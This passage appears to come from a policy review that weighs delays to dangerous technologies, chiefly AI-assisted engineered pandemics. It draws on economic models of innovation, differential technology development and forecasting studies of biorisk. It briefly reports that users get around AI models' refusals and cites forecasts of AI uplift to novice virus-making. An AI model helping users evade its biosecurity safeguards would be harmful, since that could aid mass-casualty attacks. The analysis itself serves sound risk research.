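| 5 years | 0.8% | 4% | 6 months | 0.4 points |

At 0.8% a year, five years carry as much risk as 20 years at 0.2%. Withholding therefore averts four times as much risk at the higher rate, unless rediscovery also cuts the time gained to a quarter, which cancels the increase. The answer depends on whether AI increases the danger by a larger factor than it shortens how long the secret lasts, and the date AI arrives is not enough to determine this.

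The two effects are likely to occur together, since a model that can guide an attacker through a published method may also be able to work out an unpublished one. Restricting training data could separate them. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would govern certain biological data as existing rules govern sensitive health records. The data could help AI design deadly viruses, and nobody can withdraw it once it is on the open web. If models need such data to rediscover a dangerous method, keeping the data private would also keep the method secret for longer.

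Secrets are also easier to keep for a short time. *Conjecture internal infohazard policy*, which an AI company wrote about its own research, makes this point and adds that leaks are therefore less of a problem for people who expect advanced AI soon. Suppose a secret has a 20% chance of leaking each year. It has a 33% chance of lasting five years but a 1% chance of lasting 20. On average, it protects people for 3.0 of the five years or 4.4 of the 20, so secrecy covers a larger share of the shorter period but provides fewer years of protection.

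All these figures assume that information is what attackers lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason to doubt this. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If hardly anyone with the necessary skills wants to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk may be far below 0.2%, and withholding averts correspondingly less. But this record is mostly evidence of how trained biologists behave, and weaker evidence of what a violent group without their training would do with expert help from AI.

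### Whether the defences will arrive

The defences Shulman describes rely more on wealth than on scientific breakthroughs. He expects genetic sequencing to become cheap enough to make it affordable to monitor the air in buildings for new pathogens, and thinks many nations will probably have the necessary capacity by 2050. He also imagines homes and workplaces with protection inspired by the most secure biological laboratories. Such a laboratory costs $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, while the median home in San Francisco sells for nearly $1,000 per square foot.

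Shulman guesses that some rich countries, given years of warning, could build this protection with today's technology, but only by devoting most of their economic output to it, as in the Second World War. No country would do that for a speculative threat. AI could lower this burden by making societies many times richer and supplying robots for construction and other physical work. Shulman also expects governments to spend more on protection if the danger becomes more obvious.

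On this account, the dangerous period ends when people have built and installed the defences, which could be years after an AI system first becomes capable of designing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects physical industry to grow gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots. In its simplified example, the number of automated factories then doubles every two and a half years, so a tenfold increase would take about eight years. The dangerous period could therefore last more than five years even if superintelligence arrives in five.

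Some useful defences don't require advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads a large biosecurity grant programme, describes a reusable respirator that filters out 99% of particles and can be stored for 20 years. Such respirators, cleaner air in buildings and better detection could together keep society running while researchers develop vaccines and drugs. He thinks a crash programme could put the plan in place in about two and a half years. If he is right, a short delay could be worthwhile even with advanced AI decades away.

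Snyder-Beattie accepts that attacking costs far less than defending. The United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001, while a researcher made horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. But he argues that defenders have a physical advantage, because microbes cannot pass through walls or good filters. A country that spends enough can therefore protect most of its people.

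Mirror bacteria would be harder to defend against. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. Snyder-Beattie thinks respirators might still help, but he estimates that the entire US production of antibiotics could protect only about a tenth of the population. The bacteria could also persist in soil and infect crops, so waiting for AI would reduce the risk only if AI could protect farms and ecosystems as well as people.

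### Whether AI makes biology more dangerous first

In the argument for a short delay, AI is mainly a source of protection. The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will first increase the danger. Developers may train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around the refusals, and some competitors will probably have weaker safeguards. According to the post, even perfect refusals would not solve the problem, because AI also speeds up ordinary biology. Discoveries not intended for weapons would bring scientists closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone.

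The post supposes that humanity would otherwise reach this knowledge within a hundred years. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, the danger arrives by 2036. Research by AI might be safer per discovery than research by people, but there would be far more discoveries each year and less time to respond to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, although it notes that technology can protect people too.

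One reader of the post objected that AI would also speed up the work of managing research, and pointed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find security flaws in software. Even a small head start lets defenders fix the flaws before attackers can exploit them. Another reader suggested steering AI towards monitoring for biological threats, which could buy considerable time even if it did not remove the danger.

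Defenders would need a much longer head start in biology than in software, which weakens the comparison between the two. A company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but it cannot manufacture and distribute respirators that quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, writing that pathogens spread on their own, while defenders have to detect them and then vaccinate and treat people.

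Another reader disputed the claim that nobody can yet make such a pathogen, guessing that states with modest budgets have had the ability for decades but no reason to use it. In that case, AI would mainly give smaller groups the same ability. Snyder-Beattie mentions the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. He adds that terrorist organisations typically lack the very talented scientists that the most dangerous projects would need.

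If AI raises the danger before reducing it, a short delay that starts now may end before the most dangerous years. Suppose the yearly risk in the illustration is 0.2% for three years, then 0.8% for the last two before the defences arrive, for a total of 2.2%. A two-year delay averts only 0.4 points, because it ends before the risk goes up. Withholding the method for all five years averts all 2.2 points. Secrecy averts the most risk in the later years, but AI is also most likely to rediscover the method then.

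### Hurrying or pausing AI instead

A society could also try to shorten the dangerous period by building advanced AI sooner. In the illustration with a constant yearly risk of 0.2%, bringing the defences forward by two years reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, as much as delaying the virus method by two years. But rushing increases the total risk if it adds more than 0.4 points to the chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe of the same size.

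*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* rejects this strategy. The biological danger is lowest if AI moves almost at once from speeding up research to controlling what everyone can do with it, but such a rapid change would also leave the least time to make AI safe. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that a major reason he opposed faster progress in computer hardware was that he thought the dangers of waiting were low compared with those of developing AI.

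If AI provides better filters and vaccines, people can remain in charge of their societies. But the post argues that eliminating the risk entirely would require AI to control all dangerous research. A commenter on *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, another discussion of Bostrom's book, similarly objects that preventing misuse would take a total surveillance state. People who would refuse such control or surveillance should expect the dangerous period to last longer.

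Pausing AI has the opposite effect from hurrying it, because it postpones the defences. How much risk this adds depends on what AI can already do. If a two-year pause begins while the yearly risk is still 0.2%, it adds 0.4 percentage points. If it begins after AI has raised the yearly risk to 0.8%, it adds 1.6 points. A pause therefore adds the least risk before AI gives attackers much help, and the most once AI helps them but cannot yet provide the defences.

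## How developers' choice of projects sets the pace of innovation

A pause in research delays a technology only if nobody else does the work. This problem doesn't arise in most of the models so far because they assume a single planner or company, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology improves at the same rate whatever people do. In practice, the rate depends on how much research people do and which projects they choose. If 100 of an industry's 1,000 researchers switch from one technology to another, the first slows down and the second speeds up, even though total effort stays the same.

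An early choice of design can matter for decades. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power after the Second World War, when engineers could build reactors with either heavy or light water. Heavy-water reactors were cheaper to run at first and would probably have been safer. But submarine designers chose light water, and private companies adopted it for civilian power. Light-water reactors then improved while other designs fell behind, and only Canada kept using heavy water.

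### Projects that speed later projects

The first chapter of Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, models how such a lead builds up. Each firm has a team of *s* scientists, who can work on an old technology or a new one. The quality *q* of the firm's own version of a technology grows each year by

*η* × *s* × (*λq* + *σK*).

*K* is public knowledge about the technology, such as published papers and patents, and *η* is the basic productivity of research on it. *λ* measures how much a firm learns from its own past work, and *σ* measures how much it learns from public knowledge. The new technology has a higher *η*, so it can grow faster in the long run, but people start out knowing less about it. Firms close at random, and the newcomers that replace them have only public knowledge to build on.

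A project therefore speeds up later projects in the same technology, both inside and outside the firm. Experienced firms tend to stay with the old technology because they are good at it, while newcomers are more willing to try the new one. Lensman leaves out competition for customers, so these choices depend only on accumulated knowledge.

In the chapter's numerical example, the new technology can eventually grow at 2.5% a year and the old one at 2%. Established firms learn only from their own work. A newcomer chooses the new technology if there is at least roughly 80% as much public knowledge about it as about the old one. But the industry switches only if the new technology starts at 87% or more. If it starts between those figures, the first newcomers choose it, but established firms keep improving the old technology, and later newcomers go back to the old one. Even if the new technology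 starts at 90% and the industry eventually switches, roughly three-quarters of the established firms never work on it.

These thresholds affect what a delay can achieve. Suppose the new technology is the dangerous one. A policy that cuts its starting knowledge by two percentage points prevents it from taking over if it starts at 88%, but only slows it down if it starts at 95%. A small early restriction can therefore have a large effect, but only near a tipping point that nobody can observe directly.

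If the total number of scientists stays the same but each research team is a seventh larger, growth under the old technology rises from 2.0% to 2.3% a year, because each firm builds up expertise faster. The threshold for switching also rises, but only from 87.2% to about 87.5%. If firms discount the future less, larger teams can make a switch easier instead. Lensman applies the argument to AI, where five companies now account for 22.5% of US research and development spending, nearly double their share a decade ago. The growth and threshold figures suggest that concentrating research affects the speed of progress more clearly than its direction.

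The patents of 568 US companies between 1980 and 2021 fit the model's assumptions. At a given level of research spending, a firm with a 10% larger stock of past patents files about 7% more new ones. When a new technology emerges, firms at the 80th percentile of experience file 23% fewer patents on it over the next ten years than firms at the 20th. The gap in yearly filings then closes. These are correlations, and a firm with an unusually promising line of research would have more past patents and file more new ones even if it learned nothing from its own work.

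The history of mRNA vaccines shows how long developers' choice of projects can delay a technology. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman solved the last major technical problem. Weissman expected drug companies to call at once, but he recalled, "We didn't get a single call." Four young firms, including Moderna and BioNTech, did much more to develop the technology than the twenty largest drug companies. Lensman argues that fear of competition cannot explain the large companies' smaller role, since mRNA and conventional vaccines often have different uses. The large companies were better at other things, and several took up mRNA after the COVID-19 vaccines succeeded.

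### Races that crowd the best problems

Developers also affect one another by competing to be first. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, start with two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 15 and the other 10, and a researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either within a year. Two researchers working independently on the same problem then have a 75% chance of solving it between them in that time.

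| Where the researchers work | Chance of solving the better problem | Expected value to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the better problem | 75% | 5.6 and 5.6 | 11.25 |
| One on each | 50% | 7.5 and 5.0 | 12.5 |

Society does better with one researcher on each problem. But if both are working on the better one, neither will leave, because switching would cut the researcher's expected reward from 5.6 to 5.0. A researcher who joins a race gains partly by taking the prize from someone else, which doesn't benefit society. With these chances of success, both researchers work on the better problem whenever it is worth at least a third more than the other, although they should do so only if it is worth at least twice as much.

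The waste grows over time. When one researcher wins, the rest must spend resources moving to another problem. A good problem also keeps its value if nobody solves it this year, so a planner has a reason to wait that competing researchers lack. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that markets solve good problems too soon. Patents do not help because they give people ownership of solutions, not of unsolved problems.

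This weakens one objection to slowing down a popular field. In the example, moving one researcher makes a solution to the better problem less likely this year but raises total value by 11%. If the popular problem is also dangerous, the case for moving people is stronger. This doesn't justify having them stop work altogether, because total value would fall to 7.5 if the second researcher did nothing.

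In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue that races also push firms towards easy inventions that are worth less. Firms also choose difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. An easy but dangerous technology may therefore arrive earlier than its benefits would justify, while a harder and more useful one is delayed. Correcting this is difficult because a policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but did not, and patents and prizes reward only the inventions that firms do make. In an earlier abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus add that such rewards may leave society worse off than no policy.

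### Benefits and harms that fall on others

In the second chapter of the thesis, Lensman and Rebekah Dix study cancer treatments that combine several drugs. A company that proves its drug works well with a rival's also raises the rival's sales, but cannot charge the rival for this. Companies therefore test pairs of their own patented drugs about 11 times as often as they would if they picked pairs at random. Once a drug faces generic competition, its original owner runs 59% fewer trials of combinations that include it, while other companies run 42% more. Useful treatments can arrive late because much of the benefit goes to someone other than the company that pays for the trial.

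Developers are also likely to put too little work into protective technologies. A company that develops a better way to detect outbreaks protects many people who will never pay for it. Harmful technologies get too much work because their developers, like the firms that adopt them, bear only part of the damage. Without intervention, developers may create dangerous technologies before the defences against them.

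### When to improve a harmful technology

Gans shows that society should not always move researchers away from a technology as soon as it proves harmful. In his model, a fixed group of scientists works on two versions of a general-purpose technology, *A* and *B*, over two periods. Each version may be harmful, and only using it can reveal whether it is. Different versions suit different sectors of the economy.

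Suppose each advance adds 10 to a version's value, and harm, if there is any, subtracts 15. A harmful version is then not worth using after one advance but is worth 5 after two. In the first period, *A* advances, everyone adopts it and it proves harmful, while *B* makes no progress. Scientists can now produce something worth using either by advancing *A* again, for a net value of 5, or by making a first advance in *B*, which is worth 10 minus its expected harm.

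If *B* has a 20% chance of being harmful, it is worth 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, and most scientists should work on it. If the chance is 45%, *B* is worth only 3.25, and most should continue with *A*. The choice switches from *B* to *A* when the chance of harm rises above one in three. Gans calls the decision to keep improving a harmful technology "doubling down". Without regulation, most scientists work on the leading version in either case, because they ignore the harm.

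Spreading research more evenly is therefore best when the alternative is probably safe. When the alternative is also doubtful, concentrating research can be best, but some spreading is usually still worthwhile because a sector badly suited to one version may benefit greatly from the other.

The argument for doubling down assumes that the harm stays the same while the technology improves. If harm grows in proportion to quality, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it rises from 15 to 30 after the second advance, and the net loss doubles from 5 to 10. Doubling down also fails if the harm is fixed but very large. If the harm is 25, for example, *A* is still not worth using after two advances. The case for improving a polluting engine therefore does not apply to a method for making deadlier viruses.

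### Liability after the fact and restrictions before it

Gans compares four ways of regulating a technology that has proved harmful: banning research on it, banning its use, taxing its use, and holding the people who profit from it liable for any harm. A regulator can ban or tax only a version already known to be harmful, while liability also covers harm that has not yet come to light.

Suppose that *A* and *B* have each reached a value of 20. *A* causes harm of 15, and *B* has a one-in-three chance of causing the same harm, for an expected harm of 5. The net value is then 5 for *A* and 15 for *B*. If sectors are spread evenly from those that suit *A* best to those that suit *B* best, a quarter of them should use *A*.

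| Policy | Sectors using *A* | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.50 |
| Ban on using *A* | 0% | 7.50 |
| Tax on *A*'s known harm | 20% | 8.10 |
| Liability for any harm | 25% | 8.13 |

Under the tax, too many sectors use *B*, because its users pay nothing for a harm that has not yet appeared. Under liability they expect to pay if it does, so they make the right choice. The difference between the two is slight here, and both do much better than a ban, which on these figures achieves no more than leaving *A* alone. (A ban would also send every scientist to *B*, which could speed its progress.)

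In every case in the model, liability is at least as good as the tax, and the tax is at least as good as a ban on use. A ban on research alone is the worst of the four. It leaves *A* in use at a quality where the harm still exceeds the benefit, and it prevents the improvement that might have made *A* worthwhile. This result is relevant to proposals to pause development of a technology but let people keep using the existing version.

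Liability works only if those responsible can pay. A user who gains 10 from a technology cannot be made to pay 15 in damages, so liability deters too little when the harm outweighs the benefit. Liability also fails to deter overoptimistic developers like those in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Gans accepts that prohibition becomes more attractive when the harm is very large. His ranking therefore applies best to harms that society can survive, measure and trace to someone who can pay.

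### Changing the order of technologies

Differential technology development aims to influence projects before harm appears. Sandberg credits the idea to Bostrom, who used it in a 2014 book to examine how the risks of advanced AI depend on which other technologies arrive first. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues developed it into a general approach to governing innovation. They proposed delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it.

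Several kinds of technology are worth advancing. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. Defensive technologies protect people from the danger without changing its source, as airbags do. Substitutes provide the same benefit more safely. For example, scientists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. A vaccine without a live virus might protect the animals with less risk.

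The approach requires foreseeing which technologies will be dangerous. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used his work to design a stealth bomber. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives long before anyone built one, and research that makes a virus more transmissible is obviously risky. Sandberg adds that gradual improvement and slow adoption also make prediction easier, since people can learn from early versions. General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge.

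It also requires the power to change when technologies arrive. Solar power is an encouraging example. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. A government that pays for early purchases therefore makes panels cheap sooner. Money is more effective at improving a working technology than at creating an entirely new one, which may take too long or never work. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably saved a decade or more each, but they used a noticeable part of the US budget.

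Advancing a protective technology is often easier than delaying a dangerous one, because one willing funder can be enough to start a project, while preventing one requires everybody to hold back. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe. If they judge independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead, and with fifty laboratories the chance rises to 92%, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Having several independent decision-makers helps protective work, because if ten funders each have a 20% chance of recognising a good project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will support it.

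Advancing a protective technology achieves little if the research also speeds up the dangerous one. Von Neumann thought that nobody could keep the two apart for long. Evidence on vaccines suggests that knowledge can be more separate than he thought, even between neighbouring fields. In Lensman's data, on average, 14% of the patents cited by an mRNA patent are other mRNA patents, and only 3% are conventional vaccine patents. But mRNA and conventional vaccines are both protective technologies, and a vaccine researcher who studies how a virus escapes immunity may learn exactly what an attacker needs to know.

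### How much time one developer can buy

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses, holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. If the conjecture is even roughly right, a developer who turns down a dangerous project affects only when the technology arrives and who builds it. The size of that effect depends on replaceability, which is how readily someone else would soon do the same work.

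Suppose a developer would finish a project in 12 months and a rival, working alone, would finish in 15. If the developer abstains, the technology arrives only three months later, however important the developer's work seems. At the 0.2% yearly risk in the previous section's illustration, that delay would avert 0.05 percentage points of risk. The benefits would also arrive only three months late, so replaceability reduces both what society gains and what it loses when the developer abstains. It does not reduce the loss to the developer, who may lose the whole market.

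The three-month figure is based on the rival keeping the same schedule, which it may not do. Suppose the project takes 120 months of one researcher's time, and the developer has ten researchers while the rival has eight.

| What changes when the developer abstains | Rival finishes in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 3 months |
| One of the developer's researchers joins the rival | 13.3 | 1.3 months |
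| Two of them join the rival | 12 | None |
| The rival, no longer in a race, adds two months of tests | 17 | 5 months |
| The rival loses results that would have saved it six months | 21 | 9 months |

The last row shows why the gap between two competitors can be misleading. If the rival is only three months behind because it copies the developer's published results, it would fall much further behind without them. The delay from abstaining depends on when the rival would finish if the developer stopped, not on how closely it follows while both are working. Abstaining therefore delays the technology most when others build on the developer's discoveries, as newcomers do in Lensman's model, and least when everyone draws on the same public knowledge and the developer's staff can easily find the same work elsewhere.

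The delay also depends on the number of rivals. If each rival would take another 12 months on average after the developer's finishing date, with the same chance of finishing each month until it does, a single rival means an average delay of 12 months. With four independent rivals, the first would finish after three months on average, and with twelve, after one. Any one developer would therefore find it hard to slow a crowded field, and in the races that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe, developers crowd into the fields with the largest rewards.

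Abstaining can also leave the technology to a less careful developer. Suppose the project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful developer finishes it and a 6% chance if the rival does. Abstaining then raises the risk unless people use the extra three months to cut the rival's 6% by at least a sixth. If safety research removes only 10% of the risk in a year, it would remove less than 3% of it in three months. However, this reasoning is convenient for any developer who wants to go ahead, and each may sincerely believe it is the careful one.

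Replaceability is a much weaker objection to joint restraint. Suppose five developers, each working independently, would finish in months 12, 15, 18, 24 and 36.

| Who abstains | Technology arrives in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest developer | 15 | 3 months |
| Any one of the others | 12 | None |
| The two fastest | 18 | 6 months |
| The three fastest | 24 | 12 months |
| The four fastest | 36 | 24 months |

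The fastest of the five developers could delay the technology by only three months by abstaining alone, and the other four could not delay it at all. Together, the four fastest could delay it by two years, but each would have to trust the others to stop. That is easier when the work needs large, expensive facilities that outsiders can see than when a small team can do it unnoticed. Sandberg finds that bans also tend to succeed when the work needs such facilities.

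## Estimates from forecasts of engineered pandemics

The yearly risks in the last two sections were only illustrative. Clancy tries to use evidence instead, estimating the benefits of science from economic history and its dangers from a forecasting tournament. He considers whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. His paper is the fullest attempt so far to measure the benefits and harms of a delay in the same unit.

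### A year without science

Clancy assumes that biology will eventually let small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature. From then on, everyone faces an extra chance *d* each year of dying in an engineered pandemic. Clancy calls this period the time of perils, using the phrase more narrowly than Sagan did. If science stopped for a year, the period would start a year later, but every later generation would be slightly poorer and die slightly younger.

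A simple example shows the trade-off. A parent expects a child to be born just as the danger begins. Another year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger. A child who dies young has no children, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes, one for the child and one for the grandchild. In return, the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The parent should want science to stop if *d* is above

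(0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 = 0.19%.

The full model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in every future year. A healthy year at today's income counts as 2, and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling everyone's income for a year adds 0.69 per person. These are the other main assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Income growth from science and technology | 1% a year | About half of US growth since the 1950s |
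| Growth in the year the pause affects | 0.75% | How many patents draw on science, plus judgement |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% | Studies of child mortality, plus judgement |
| Time from research to its average worldwide benefit | 74 years | 20 years to become technology, 54 to spread |
| Start of the time of perils | In 15 years | Tournament forecasts |
| Chance that the world changes beyond prediction | 2% a year | Mostly the chance of transformative AI |

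The last row works like a discount rate because the model leaves out the years after civilisation collapses or AI transforms society. Past trends can't be used to estimate what a year of science would have achieved after either event. The 74-year gap favours a pause because an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, while new medicines and machines take decades to reach the average person. The danger therefore begins almost 60 years before the benefits.

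Even so, the benefits are large enough to outweigh considerable danger. In Clancy's preferred version, a pause is worthwhile only if *d* exceeds 0.13%, or about 10.6 million extra deaths a year, which is roughly the number of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2021. In a simpler version, in which the population never stops growing, the estimated value of science is almost five times as high, but the break-even point is similar, at 0.15%.

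### The forecasting tournament

The risk estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. The other 80 were experts on various catastrophic risks, but only 14 of them specialised in biosecurity.

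Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally debated them with the other group. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

The table gives the median final forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

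| By the end of | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

To calculate *d* from these figures, Clancy converts them to yearly risks and adjusts for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe changes the world first. Clancy then fits a jump in risk, in about 2037, to the forecasts for 2030 and 2050. The model keeps the risk at this higher level afterwards, although the forecasts for 2100 imply that it falls. Clancy also assumes that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average, and that a worse one short of extinction kills 20%.

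The resulting value of *d* is 0.0021% for superforecasters and 0.0385% for experts, or about 170,000 and 3.1 million extra deaths a year. At these rates, the extra deaths would equal COVID-19's 2021 death toll every 48 years on the superforecasters' estimate and every two and a half years on the experts'.

| Forecast | Extra yearly chance of death | Good done by a dollar of science, relative to a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 |
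|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 times |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | None |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 18, but science is worth continuing under either one. The experts' estimate would have to more than triple to change that conclusion, and the superforecasters' would have to rise about sixty-fold.

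### Extinction changes the answer

These calculations treat a pandemic as a loss of the people who die in it. Extinction would also destroy whatever future humanity might have had after AI or something else transformed the world. Clancy therefore models it separately. If *x* is the yearly risk of extinction during the time of perils and *V* is the value of that later future, the extra loss from a year of science is

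*x* × *V* × 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98*x*).

Here 0.02 is the yearly chance of reaching the later future. The fraction is close to 1 when *x* is small, so the loss is roughly *x* × *V*.

Under the experts' forecast of ordinary deaths, a year of science has a net benefit equal to about eight days of the whole world's present wellbeing. That is a large return on what the world spends on research. But the experts' forecasts also imply an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year. If the future is worth 95 years of present wellbeing, the expected loss from that risk is also about eight days, which cancels the benefit.

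| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly extinction risk | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| A pause is worthwhile if the later future is worth more than | 19,000 years of present wellbeing | 95 years of present wellbeing |

The groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 143, which is enough to affect the case for a pause. Many people would value humanity's future at more than 95 years of the present, so they should favour a pause if they believe the experts. If they believe the superforecasters, they should favour one only if they give great weight to the distant future. With steady growth and a constant population, the future is worth 95 years of the present at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and 19,000 years at about 0.05%. On the impersonal view, even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk could justify a pause.

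### Whose forecast to believe

Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters. First, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. People who understand opposing arguments may well judge them better, but they can predict others' forecasts accurately and still be wrong about the risk.

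Second, some participants seem to have been pessimistic about everything. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. The risk of an asteroid impact has little to do with AI, so Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe.

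The last reason is the experts' record. In a 2014 report led by the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman, experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, but apparently only one took place. This is weak evidence, because even if the forecast was accurate and attacks were independent, there would be one or none about a quarter of the time.

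### Slowing science or making it safer

Clancy estimates a 25% chance that the experts are right. Even then, a pause would achieve nothing if scientists had already published the discoveries that make the weapons possible. Science might also shorten the dangerous period by producing defences. About one in 20 new papers after May 2020 concerned COVID-19, which suggests that researchers respond quickly to a crisis. If each of these possibilities has a 50% chance, the chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction is 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%.

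Even if there is only a 6% chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk applies, a pause is worthwhile if the later future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. This calculation leaves out the possibility that faster science prevents extinction. Clancy declines to make such a calculation, partly because he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience.

The paper concludes that policymakers should treat speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals, with separate policies. It compares this to climate policy, where a government can encourage economic growth and subsidise clean energy at the same time. A general improvement in science would not be enough to make it safe. In the model, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to humanity's exposure. A reform that brought discoveries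 forward by a year would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to compensate, whereas a typical year of science cuts ordinary death rates by about 0.26%.

The case against pausing all science does not extend to the most dangerous fields. If one field supplied 1% of the benefits of science but created all of the new danger, the break-even risk for pausing that field alone would be about 0.0013%, below even the superforecasters' estimate. Clancy makes an exception for fields with unusually obvious risks, such as gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities.

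### Newer forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The tournament took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and forecasters have since looked more closely at how AI might help an attacker. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

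Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when the researchers ran the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus. Even with that capability, they put the risk at 0.4% if developers prevented users from getting around their models' refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If they are right, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk without delaying biology.

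The risk rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than the pandemics in the tournament, which kill at least 80 million. The increase would reach Clancy's break-even point only if the epidemics killed an average of about 880 million people each.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) directly estimates deaths from attacks by individuals and very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the chance that each would try, escape detection and start an epidemic. If AI taught laboratory skills and helped to plan attacks, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

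Those 12,000 extra deaths are equivalent to a *d* of 0.00015%, about a fourteenth of the superforecasters' figure. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year, or almost a million at the top of Righetti's range. Even a million would be less than a tenth of the deaths needed to justify pausing all science. But the model leaves out attacks by states and assumes that an epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, so it provides little evidence about the extreme pandemics that matter most in the tournament forecasts.

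### How the forecasters have done

Recent AI progress is a reason to doubt superforecasters' predictions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

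Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help in the laboratory. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting the basic steps in making a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with forecasts made beforehand.

| | With internet only | With internet and AI |
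|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Novices who completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

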